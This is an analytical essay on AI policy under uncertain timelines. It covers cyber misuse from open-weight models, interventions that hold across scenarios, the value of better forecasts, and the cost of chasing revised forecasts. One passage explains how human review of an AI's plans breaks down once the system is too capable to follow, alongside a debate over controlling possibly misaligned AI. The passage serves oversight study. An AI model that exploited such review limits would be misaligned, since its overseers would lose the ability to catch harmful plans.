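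Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, since it draws on ordinary programming skill. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them rose more than the company intended. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges. The filtering may have reduced its hacking ability, but the model remained very capable.

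Even a partial safeguard could change the payoff table. Misuse filters on hosted models scored 8 in the closed scenarios but only 2 in the open ones, because 75% of misuse moved to open-weight models. If safeguards built into those models stopped a third of the misuse that moved, the two measures together would prevent half as much misuse as the filters alone do in the closed scenarios, and would score 4. On the evidence so far, a planner could defend that assumption for some biological misuse but not for hacking.

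### The argument over open weights

People who favour openness have good reasons that don't depend on cybersecurity. AISI notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their work, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's own. Openness also spreads power. The order that cut off Mythos 5 in June shows why a government might want the power to recall a dangerous model, and why a hospital abroad might not want to depend on one that another country can switch off.

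Critics reply that a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. If it finds in March that the model it published in January can help people build weapons, it can only issue a warning. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote after the launch of GLM-5.3 that open models with hacking ability near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." OpenAI has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells closed models, but that interest does not affect whether a published model can be recalled.

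The dispute is partly about how much harm a published model does. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that if Mythos had leaked in April, the leak would have accelerated existing trouble rather than created a new kind of danger. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of a change. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October", then followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, difficult change in how the industry handles software.

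Some data supports the calmer view. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck said that the number of reported flaws had risen sharply, but the number that attackers exploited was not growing from year to year. His figures cover the first half of 2026, before GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, so they can't show what happens once attackers have a model like it.

#### How the expected lag shapes the choice

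The two sides also fund different things because they expect open models to lag by different amounts. In the gradual scenarios of the worked table, if open models are two years behind, misuse filters score 8 and hardening infrastructure scores 4. If open models are three months behind, misuse filters score 2 and hardening infrastructure scores 8.

| Chance of a two-year lag | Misuse filters | Hardening infrastructure |
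|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 7.2 |

Someone who expects a long lag will prefer filters, customer checks and restricted releases, because these work against most attackers for most of the time that matters. Someone who expects a short lag will favour patching and resilience, and may also want defenders to have strong open models as soon as possible. Lambert thinks open models help to balance attack and defence, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. The many organisations outside Glasswing may have access only to public models.

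People who fear short lags may also support the opposite policy, banning or delaying the publication of weights to lengthen the lag. The effect depends on whose models the policy covers. The best open model in Raschka's December measurement was Chinese, so an American ban would have left the lag at 93 days. To lengthen it, governments would need China's cooperation, or Chinese companies would have to choose to withhold or delay their weights.

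Z.ai made such a choice on a small scale when it delayed releasing weights for two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. If defenders need six months, two extra weeks let them finish about another twelfth of the work. Three months would let them finish half, but a company that waited that long would probably lose users to whichever rival released first.

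Two people who both expect a three-month lag may still disagree about open weights. One may oppose them because each release is permanent, while the other may accept the extra attacks to keep a few companies from controlling AI. A payoff table that counts only cyberattacks would leave out the second person's concern about concentration of power.

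## Interventions that stay useful in every scenario

Misuse filters lose most of their value when open-weight models catch up, and so do slow laws in a fast takeoff. Three groups have looked for interventions that help in all of these cases. Staff at CFG scored policies against five scenarios, two sets of writers with opposing forecasts listed what they could agree on, and RAND sorted policies by how much they depend on timelines.

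### CFG's twenty options

In the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* (2026), Janků, Bogerd and colleagues tested over forty policy options for Europe against the think tank's own scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff. Seven staff members independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability (how easily it could win support) and difficulty of implementation. They also judged how each option would do in each scenario, stated how confident they were in recommending it, and picked their ten favourites. The think tank kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes.

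CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven scorers saw significant downsides in particular scenarios, or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about. An option could therefore go unflagged even if two scorers expected it to backfire in an arms race. A flag did not rule an option out.

CFG describes each option's value in each scenario in words. The table compares four of the twenty.

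| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening models against misuse | Critical | Less urgent | Essential | Enables joint safety work | Highly valuable |
| Verification technology | Less in demand | Moderate | Essential | Essential | Important |
| Partnerships with other middle powers | Valuable | Critical | Essential | Important | Moderate |
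| AI expertise in government | Valuable | Important | Essential | Vital | Essential |

All four interventions are useful in every scenario, but how useful each one is varies. Research on hardening models matters most in Plateau, where open-weight models spread widely, and less in Big AI, where restrictions already limit access to them. Verification technology, such as hardware that records where a developer trains a model, is essential when rival states need to check each other's promises, but few people would need it soon in Plateau. A government that could fund only one of the two would still need to judge which scenario is more likely.

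In the Big AI scenario, Europe could join the middle powers (Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India) in negotiating with dominant AI companies, which might otherwise demand different concessions from each country. In the Takeoff scenario, AI develops faster than diplomacy, but existing partnerships would still help in an emergency.

These ratings are hard to use in a calculation because it is unclear whether "critical" is better than "essential", or by how much. CFG describes its scores as indicative rather than precise, and the report is inconsistent about which options are most urgent. Its summary lists six very urgent options, including hiring experts and hardening models. Its conclusion also refers to six, but replaces those two with simpler digital regulation and stronger leverage over the supply of computer chips.

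CFG acknowledges that its method relies on expert judgement and doesn't capture how the options depend on one another. The second limitation is serious because CFG also says the options work as a system and governments shouldn't pick and choose among them. For example, its proposed "CERN for AI", a joint research institute, needs computing power that another option would provide. If an option works only when governments also adopt two others, and each of those has an independent 70% chance of adoption, the chance that both are adopted is 49%. A score that assumes both will be adopted is therefore about twice as high as it should be.

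### What two opposing camps agree on

One camp is the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. The other is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took time to spread.

In July 2025, people from both camps attended a two-day workshop and tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they failed. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, drafted a joint statement, and the others revised it until they were satisfied. The result was Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which both camps endorse these measures:

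- Fund alignment research, but treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and don't rely on alignment as the only defence.
- Don't give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors evaluate models during and after training.
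- Protect whistleblowers, and create safe harbours for independent safety researchers.
- Build technical expertise in government to follow what AI can do and how it is spreading.
- Help AI spread through the economy, partly so that defenders learn to use it against cyberattacks.
- Watch for rapid, secret improvement in AI inside a company, and make sure that information about capabilities and safety incidents reaches the public quickly.

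But the two camps disagree about whether other safeguards can replace alignment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The *AI 2027* camp agrees that other controls can help with weaker systems, but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims, including the claim that control is sufficient.

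Suppose a company has reviewers check each of an AI system's plans before it can act. This works as long as the reviewers can recognise a harmful plan. If the system becomes so capable that they can't follow its plans, they must either reject useful work or trust the system, which is safe only if it is aligned. Kapoor and Narayanan expect limits outside the AI system to keep constraining it even as it becomes more capable.

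So both camps would fund alignment research, but probably not equally. In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues call alignment only one of many defences. They want resilience, which they consider the most neglected, to become central. Someone who thinks the other defences will fail against the most capable systems would put much more of the budget into alignment.

#### Forecasts that have aged badly

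The joint essay also contains forecasts that both camps shared, including that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write the essay, but a year later they and their colleagues thought that AI might well reach roughly this level before 2028. The original forecast hasn't yet proved wrong, but the two camps no longer share it.

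Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast has also failed already in at least one field, because AI models solved long-standing open problems in mathematics during 2026. The essay describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that can't work alone for long, which looks dated now that models can build complete cyberattacks by themselves. Its prediction that in 2029 AI might still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, could yet prove right.

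The joint essay proposes measures meant to make sense in any future, so they should remain useful despite these failures, and mostly they do. Auditors and government experts are at least as useful if AI improves faster than expected, provided they are in place by then. But Lifland and colleagues now also want an industry-wide pause, ideally followed by an international agreement. The essay includes neither, so their camp now considers the shared measures far from sufficient.

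### RAND's division by timeline

Sarma and colleagues start from a dispute about whether governments should plan mainly for short timelines. Supporters argue that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. They add that if it arrives in 2050 instead, the early spending will still have paid for useful expertise and evaluation.

Critics reply that the money could have gone to today's problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. People can also justify almost any safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

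Sarma and colleagues respond by looking for policies that are valuable either way. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in AI's abilities, and forums for international coordination. For AI companies, they add safety research and evaluation, and for research funders, better forecasting methods and better measures of what AI can do.

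Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements suit short timelines, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers suits long ones. Sarma and colleagues would support AI research, infrastructure and training continuously whatever the forecast, because stopping and starting is expensive.

Some work within a policy area can depend on how AI develops while other work doesn't. How much a government should eventually pay in unemployment benefits does depend on it, and the government can wait for job losses to appear before raising them. But the system that pays those benefits has to be built before then. Sarma and colleagues point out that setting aside money, expanding retraining programmes and creating benefits that move with workers between jobs take years of legislative and administrative work. If that preparation starts now,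 it will be useful whether job losses come early or late.

They define "robust" using the dates 2030 and 2050, with a separate case for AI that comes from a fundamentally different approach. That leaves out 2027, when Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their preparations may not be ready if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, and recommend starting immediately with whatever governments can do quickly.

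### What appears on all three lists

| Measure | CFG | Joint essay | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation of AI from outside the developer | As part of other options | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking AI's progress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes, for AI companies |
| International coordination | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI-powered cyber defence | Yes | Mentioned as a benefit of wider AI use | No |

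Technical expertise in government has the strongest support. Evaluation also appears on every list, although CFG has no separate option for it. CFG instead proposes hiring experts who can judge AI risks and building secure data centres where outside auditors could examine American and Chinese models.

Both measures help a government choose a response, so their value doesn't depend on which response is right. Suppose a ministry has two emergency plans and time to carry out only one. The right plan is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the ministry has to guess, it can expect 5. If it has experts who identify the right plan 80% of the time, it can expect 8, so the experts add 3 whichever plan is right. Money spent preparing only one plan would be wasted if the other were needed.

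The experts add this value only if ministers listen to them. If ministers ignore the advice half the time and guess instead, the gain falls from 3 to 1.5. CFG therefore recommends putting experts in units with real authority instead of purely advisory ones. It also wants governments to pay close to industry salaries and to bypass hiring procedures that take many months.

CFG's examples show how much the results of investing in government expertise depend on how it is done. The Dutch government asked its Scientific Council for Government Policy to study AI and public values. According to CFG, the council took three and a half years to produce a 500-page report, which came out three weeks before ChatGPT and didn't mention large language models. The UK's AI Security Institute recruited former OpenAI and DeepMind staff within months. The EU's AI Office mostly had to hire more junior people because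 of bureaucracy and limits on pay.

### Are these just the mild measures?

When people with opposing views write a list together, each side can remove whatever it dislikes. The remaining measures may be there because they are too mild or vague for anyone to oppose. CFG also says it preferred robust, tractable options to those that were politically difficult or useful mainly in one scenario. The list could therefore omit a treaty to halt AI development even if that treaty would be the most valuable measure in one scenario.

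The bar for calling an intervention robust is also low, because any score above zero in every scenario is enough. All five interventions in the worked table of four scenarios meet it, including broad legislation, which scores only 1 in both fast scenarios. Only government evaluation capacity, hardening infrastructure and ready-to-use safety measures score at least 3 in every scenario, and only evaluation capacity scores at least 4. A list of robust interventions is therefore more informative if it states a minimum score.

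In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan partly answer the objection that these interventions are too mild. They argue that even relatively "easy" policies that different sides can accept will be a huge challenge in practice. If governments can't manage these, there is little hope for the far more radical measures that people worried about imminent superintelligence want.

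CFG gave at least eight of its twenty options the highest difficulty rating, including hiring experts and building verification technology. Some of the shared measures would also be quite restrictive if governments applied them literally. For example, keeping AI from autonomous control over data centres would stop a company from letting AI agents run the computers it uses to train their successors.

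Vagueness is harder to excuse, because a government can claim to have "built technical expertise" after hiring five people or five hundred. None of the three groups says how many experts a government needs, though CFG gives the most detail about how to hire them.

### How independent are the three lists?

The three groups that reached this conclusion overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All seven of CFG's scorers worked for the organisation that had written the scenarios. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) was one of the two main sources for CFG's first list of options. Its contributors included researchers from RAND Europe, as well as Daan Juijn, David Janků and Max Reddel, who also helped write CFG's report.

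RAND's report is connected to the joint essay, since Sarma and colleagues thank both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan for feedback. They say that language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. A language model asked for sensible AI policies may well suggest the ones people already recommend most often. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

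The joint essay is the best evidence of the three because its writers had publicly disagreed with each other for months. Kokotajlo and Kapoor both favour expertise even though they have different pictures of AI's future, whereas seven colleagues may all favour it because they share the same picture.

But both camps assume that AI will be at least as important as the internet and that governments should have a large part in managing it. Neither includes anyone with the libertarian worry, mentioned by Bullock, that a more capable government will regulate too much. Adding a few people with that worry to a scoring panel would test the result better than adding seven more think-tank staff.

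### The argument that no robust strategy exists

Some people in AI governance doubt that any strategy works well in every scenario. What is politically possible differs greatly between the next two to five years and the next several decades, so the best work for one timeline may be nearly useless for the other. If AGI is three years away, someone who wants to influence policy should perhaps join a state government or the current administration immediately. If it is thirty years away, they might do better to spend a decade becoming an expert. A compromise, such as a two-year degree followed by a junior job, could be a poor choice in both cases.

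This argument is strongest for individuals, who can't follow two careers at once. A government can hire experienced people this year while paying to train others for the next decade.

The argument also shows only that no strategy is dominant, and a robust strategy doesn't have to be dominant. To be worth choosing, it should do better than dividing the money between specialised interventions. In the two-column table, emergency security scores 8 if critical systems arrive in two years and −1 if they arrive in ten, while the law scores 0 and 10. If half the money buys half the effect, including half the harm, splitting the budget equally between them scores −0.5 + 5, or 4.5, on the ten-year timeline.

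| Choice | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half on emergency security, half on the law | 4 | 4.5 |
| All on government expertise | 4 | 8 |
| All on government expertise, if it scored only 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 |

With the original scores, expertise does as well as the divided budget on the short timeline and much better on the long one. With the lower scores in the last row, it does worse on both. The sceptics would then be right about expertise, even though it would still be useful on both timelines.

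Whether expertise deserves its original scores depends largely on how fast a government can hire. The stress test described earlier allowed nine months for hiring and six for security clearance, so the experts started work after 15 months, nine months before critical systems arrived. CFG reports that clearance can take 6 to 18 months. If it took 18, the experts would start after 27 months, three months after the systems arrived.

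If new experts could do nothing useful until they received clearance, expertise would score 0 on the two-year timeline and 8 on the ten-year one. Spending the whole budget on the five-year law would score 0 and 10, which is equal on the first timeline and better on the second. A government could avoid much of this delay by giving new experts unclassified work, such as testing publicly available models, while they wait for clearance.

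## When a better forecast would change the choice

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. To calculate it for a forecast, a planner finds the best choice for each possible result, averages the values of those choices, and subtracts the value of the best choice without the forecast. If the planner would choose the same intervention whatever the result, even a perfectly accurate forecast has no value for that choice.

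### What a funder gains from knowing the scenario

In the worked table of five interventions, the four scenarios are equally likely. A funder who doesn't know which one will occur should choose ready-to-use safety measures, which have the highest mean score, 5.75. A funder who knew the scenario could choose legislation in gradual-closed (9), hardening infrastructure in gradual-open (8), and ready-to-use measures in fast-closed (10) and fast-open (6). These scores average 8.25, so knowing the scenario raises the expected score by 2.5 points.

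| What the funder knows | Best choice | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ready-to-use measures | 5.75 | – |
| Only openness | Misuse filters if closed, hardening if open | 7.25 | 1.5 |
| Only takeoff speed | Legislation if gradual, ready-to-use measures if fast | 8 | 2.25 |
| Both | As listed above | 8.25 | 2.5 |

The gains from learning takeoff speed alone and openness alone add up to 3.75, but learning both adds only 2.5 because the gains overlap. If the funder knows that takeoff will be fast, it chooses ready-to-use measures whether models are open or closed. If it knows that takeoff will be gradual, learning about openness lets it choose between legislation and hardening, which raises the expected score from 8 to 8.5. A gradual takeoff has a 50% chance, so this adds only 0.25 on average. A funder who can commission one study at a time should start with takeoff speed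 and pay for a study of openness only if takeoff looks gradual.

### Why high exposure is not enough

Legislation has the largest exposure in the table, losing 7 points on average when takeoff is fast. But if government evaluation capacity scored 11 in every scenario, the funder would always choose it, so forecasts would have no value, even though the exposures of the other four interventions would be unchanged.

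Exposure can also rise without making a forecast more valuable. If a fast takeoff raised the stakes enough to add 5 points to all five interventions in the fast scenarios, misuse filters, which now score the same at either speed, would score 5 points higher when takeoff is fast. Knowing the takeoff speed would still be worth 2.25, because the same interventions would come first by the same margins. A forecast is valuable when it could change which intervention ranks first and the wrong choice would score much lower.

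### Forecasts that are sometimes wrong

Suppose a study predicts either a fast or a gradual takeoff, and is right 70% of the time in both cases. If it predicts a fast takeoff, the chance of one rises from 50% to 70%. Ready-to-use measures then have an expected score of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3.5, or 6.65, so the funder chooses them, as it would have without the study. If the study predicts a gradual takeoff, legislation has an expected score of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1, or 5.9, against 4.85 for ready-to-use measures, so the funder chooses legislation instead.

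Each prediction is equally likely, so the funder can expect 6.275 points on average. This makes the study worth 0.525 points, less than a quarter of the 2.25 that perfect knowledge of takeoff speed is worth.

| Accuracy of the study | Choice if it predicts a gradual takeoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ready-to-use measures | 0 |
| 60% | Government evaluation capacity | 0.15 |
| 70% | Legislation | 0.525 |
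| 80% | Legislation | 1.1 |
| 90% | Legislation | 1.675 |
| 100% | Legislation | 2.25 |

Below about 54.5% accuracy, the study doesn't help the funder, who would choose ready-to-use measures whatever it predicted. Between about 54.5% and 67%, a prediction of gradual takeoff is a good enough reason to abandon those measures, but not to risk everything on legislation. The best choice is then evaluation capacity, which does fairly well at either speed.

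To decide how much to pay for a study, the funder has to convert points into money. If it has $10 million and an intervention's value is proportional to spending, it could spend up to about $840,000 on the 70% study and still do as well as it would without the study. Several funders can use the same study, so together they could justify a more expensive one.

The funder's existing beliefs matter as much as the study's accuracy. If it already thinks a fast takeoff is 90% likely, even perfect knowledge of takeoff speed is worth only 0.45 points. The 70%-accurate study is worth nothing, because after a prediction of gradual takeoff the funder would still put the chance of a fast one at 79% and choose ready-to-use measures.

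The accuracy of AI forecasts is hard to judge because most of the predicted events haven't happened yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from earlier predictions that had failed. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18.

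A planner can correct for a bias like this if it is stable. In the worked example, a study that is wrong 70% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the funder can reverse its predictions. But 18 months is a short record, and forecasters who learn that their forecasts were too slow may overcorrect.

### Cook's model of spending

In 2022 Tristan Cook calculated what better timeline forecasts would be worth to a funder deciding how fast to spend its money. He extended the spending model he had built with Corlouer to a funder unsure which of two forecasts to believe. The short forecast has a median AGI date of 2027 and a 50% chance that AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030. The medium forecast has a median of 2039 and a 50% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2060.

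Cook worked out the best spending schedule for each forecast, then calculated how well each schedule would do if the other forecast were right. He measured this by the probability that AGI goes well, with a discount for later dates. These are his results when AI safety is moderately hard:

| Schedule | If timelines are short | If timelines are medium |
|---|---|---|
| Best for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 |
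| Best for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 |

If timelines are short, switching to the right schedule raises utility from 0.178 to 0.213, or 20%. If they are medium, it raises utility from 0.127 to 0.172, or 35%. The summary of Cook's post instead gives the 40% and 20% quoted earlier, with the larger gain going to a funder who wrongly believed in medium timelines. But the four utilities and Cook's discussion of his results both indicate that wrongly being sure of short timelines is the worse mistake in his model. This counts against using the model to support a general preference for preparing for short timelines.

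These gains apply to a funder who is nearly certain of a forecast that turns out to be wrong. A funder who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely has less to gain. For that funder, the medium schedule gives an average of 0.175, and always choosing the right schedule would give 0.1925, which is 10% more. The true gain is probably smaller, because a compromise between the two schedules could do better than 0.175.

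Cook found that the funder gains almost nothing from changing their confidence in either forecast by less than 10 percentage points. This makes sense because the spending rate can vary smoothly. A small change in confidence changes the best rate only slightly, and a rate slightly away from the best does nearly as well. But for someone choosing between two jobs, a small change in confidence can change the decision.

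Cook also thought the AI safety community was spending far too slowly even for medium timelines. If so, funders could have started spending more without first settling which forecast was right.

The dates in the model are outdated. A funder in 2022 had about five years to spend its money before the median date in the short forecast, while a funder in December 2026 has about one. The utilities therefore can't guide spending today, but a funder can still use the method with new forecasts. The method's four numbers are enough to check whether the answer matters.

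### Whether timelines deserve so much attention

Some people in AI safety think the field spends too much time on timelines. *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that alignment researchers need to know whether there is a real chance of a takeoff within about 18 months, because they would then have to work with the best ideas they already had. Whether AGI is 10 or 100 years away doesn't particularly matter, on the post's account. One reader put the cut-off at about five years. The claim covers only alignment research, and another reader worried that people would apply it to strategy in general.

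In 2022 most forecasters were confident that no takeoff would happen within 18 months, so the argument implied that timelines could be ignored. It now implies that timelines matter. If AI may be able to replace AI researchers during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the 18-month cut-off falls in the middle of the range that forecasters disagree about.

Brundage made a broader argument in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated*, drawing partly on his experience at OpenAI. He and his colleagues were very confident in 2020 that AI would get much better at producing text and images by 2022. They were right, but the forecast didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to examine each new system, discover risks nobody had anticipated, and coordinate with other organisations. Brundage also argued that further timeline research has diminishing returns, since earlier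 work had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility.

In the worked table, improving the study's accuracy from 50% to 60% adds only 0.15 points, but going from 70% to 80% adds 0.575, because by then the funder is acting on the result. So the returns to accuracy can increase even after the basic point has been made. Brundage could still be right overall if extra accuracy is very hard to get, which seems likely for events with no precedent.

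The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Brundage that some interventions are large enough to use up most of a philanthropic budget. His examples included AI laboratories, chip production and American political spending, which could absorb billions of dollars a year. When an intervention helps only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of that justifies spending twice as much on it. Shulman added that a technology that needs 30 years to have an effect loses more than half its value if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage agreed that funding a preferred AI laboratory could be more sensitive to timelines than his own examples from AI policy, though less than it first appears.

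*Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* argues that the work that persuaded people AGI was at least 10% likely was valuable, but that it is not very important to distinguish a 30% chance by 2030 and 80% by 2050 from a 15% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2050. By Shulman's rule, though, that difference would halve the budget for anything useful only if AGI arrives by 2030, even if it probably wouldn't change a person's decision about whether to work on AI safety at all.

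#### The case for choosing robust interventions instead

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that people make bad decisions because of forecasts. She describes people who abandon projects that would have their greatest effect in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and usually worse. They treat the median forecast date for AGI as a deadline, although a project can do good before it is finished and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving later. She recommends interventions such as campaigning for a pause, which she considers useful across a wide range of timelines.

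Readers of her post gave examples of choices that do depend on the date. A person who wants to influence American AI policy might specialise in working with Republicans if the main decisions come before January 2029, when the current administration's term ends. If they come later, Democrats have a reasonable chance of holding the presidency. The date also affects whether a student should leave university and when a philanthropist should spend. Another reader thought the difference between five and seven years did not matter for policy itself, because governments would need the same measures.

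Even a campaign for a pause may depend on timelines more than Elmore thinks. One reader cited Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early could make it harder to get one when it would do the most good. Elmore replied that nobody can time this well, and that people need years to get used to the idea. If she is right, campaigners should start now whatever the forecast, but if Shulman is right, the best time to start depends heavily on it.

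#### What forecasting is for if the plan is robust

Sarma and colleagues recommend robust investments and say better forecasting would add to them by helping decision-makers choose what to watch and recognise when to reconsider policies that depend on timelines. Better tests of AI would also help decision-makers distinguish real progress from high scores a developer got by training for the test. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment much more reliable signals than predictions of a particular year.

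A government can hire technical experts without a forecast, but it needs some evidence of how AI is progressing to know when those experts should stop testing public models and start preparing for an emergency.

Sarma and colleagues go further in a note on recent forecasts, calling the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". A government would plausibly hire experts in either case, but for 2027 it would need a faster way to hire them. If hiring and security clearance take 15 months, as in the earlier stress test, experts whom it starts recruiting in December 2026 will be ready in March 2028. They would have 33 months to work if AGI arrived at the end of 2030, but would be too late if it arrived at the end of 2027.

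### Weighting timelines by the decisions that matter

Timelines usually measure the years until AI has a given capability. A post on the blog Multiplier proposes measuring the years until people make the most important decisions about AI, and treating those decisions as spread over many years. It calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage". Leverage means how much difference a person's work can make to the decisions made in a given period.

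Suppose someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036, after which it would no longer matter. If they treat the median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, as a deadline, they would have seven years of work without the degree. With it, they would have five years at 1.4 times the effect, which also equals seven, so the two options tie.

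Multiplier then replaces the deadline with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of how the importance of decisions is spread over time. It multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage and rescales the products to total 100%.

| Period | Share of importance | Leverage | Product | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
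| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

If only importance counts, the degree is slightly better. Work up to 2036 scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 without the degree and 1.4 × 45 = 63 with it, and the years after 2036 are the same in both cases. Once leverage is included, skipping the degree scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63 because the student misses the two years in which work makes the most difference.

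The post assumes more leverage on short timelines because the problem is more neglected and work on it is easier to target. But it says the multipliers of 3 and 1/3 may be totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question.

The degree stops being worthwhile once leverage before 2029 exceeds 1.2 times leverage from 2029 to 2036, because 1.2 × 15 + 45 is 63. A multiplier far below 3 is therefore enough to change the choice. Even with equal leverage, the degree stops being worthwhile if more than 18% of the importance falls before 2029 and the 2029–2036 shares stay the same. This student is close to the point where the choice changes, so they have good reason to care about a forecast that someone further from that point could ignore.

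By contrast, Forethought tentatively expects work on improving a future without an AI takeover to have more leverage on long timelines. Suppose a student who wants to do that work has half as much leverage before 2029 as afterwards. Skipping the degree would then score 52.5 and taking it would score 63, so the student should take it. Two people who share Greenblatt's estimates can therefore be right to make different choices if they work on different problems.

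### The cost of following every revision

Timeline forecasts have changed direction several times in the last two years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records the median dates that two of the project's forecasters gave for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every task.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
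|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| November 2026 | Part of a group giving a 35–65% chance before 2028 | Part of the same group |

Some of these changes were responses to AI's progress. Kokotajlo moved his date to 2030 because AI seemed to be improving more slowly than in the group's scenario. Others came from changes to the forecasting models. Lifland moved his date back in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the group's model, and again in November after early results from a new one. A planner who followed his forecasts was therefore responding partly to changes in the models rather than to changes in AI.

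The group's forecasts then moved back towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automating coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, and that they felt somewhat more confident because their methods had improved. The large revision of November 2026 followed less than three months later, and the forecasters could not settle on why their model had missed the acceleration.

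Suppose a funder follows every large change in the forecast. In April 2025 it starts an emergency security team, which takes six months to hire and become useful. In November 2025 it closes the team and starts one to work on legislation, which also takes six months. In November 2026 it switches back to security. By May 2027, after 25 months, it has had one month of useful security work and six months of work on a law that needs five years. A funder who had kept the security team throughout would have had 19 months of useful work.

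Misreading a forecast can also lead to a worse choice. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superintelligence arriving in 2027, and many readers took this to mean that the writers thought it would probably arrive by then. The writers later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, a reader who had taken 2027 as the median might have thought it had moved by three years instead of two.

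#### Which revisions would have changed the choice

A planner can avoid most of this by finding the probabilities at which the best choice changes. In the first payoff table, critical systems arrive in either two years or ten. The five-year law has the highest expected score if the chance of the two-year timeline is below 33%, technical expertise in government does if it is between 33% and 69%, and emergency security does if it is above 69%.

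Suppose the funder's estimate of that chance was 60% in April 2025, fell to 40% in November 2025, and rose to 80% in November 2026. The 20-point drop should not have changed the funder's choice, because expertise was the best option at both 60% and 40%. At 80%, emergency security has an expected score of 6.2, against 4.8 for expertise, so switching is worthwhile if the switch itself would reduce the score by less than 1.4 points.

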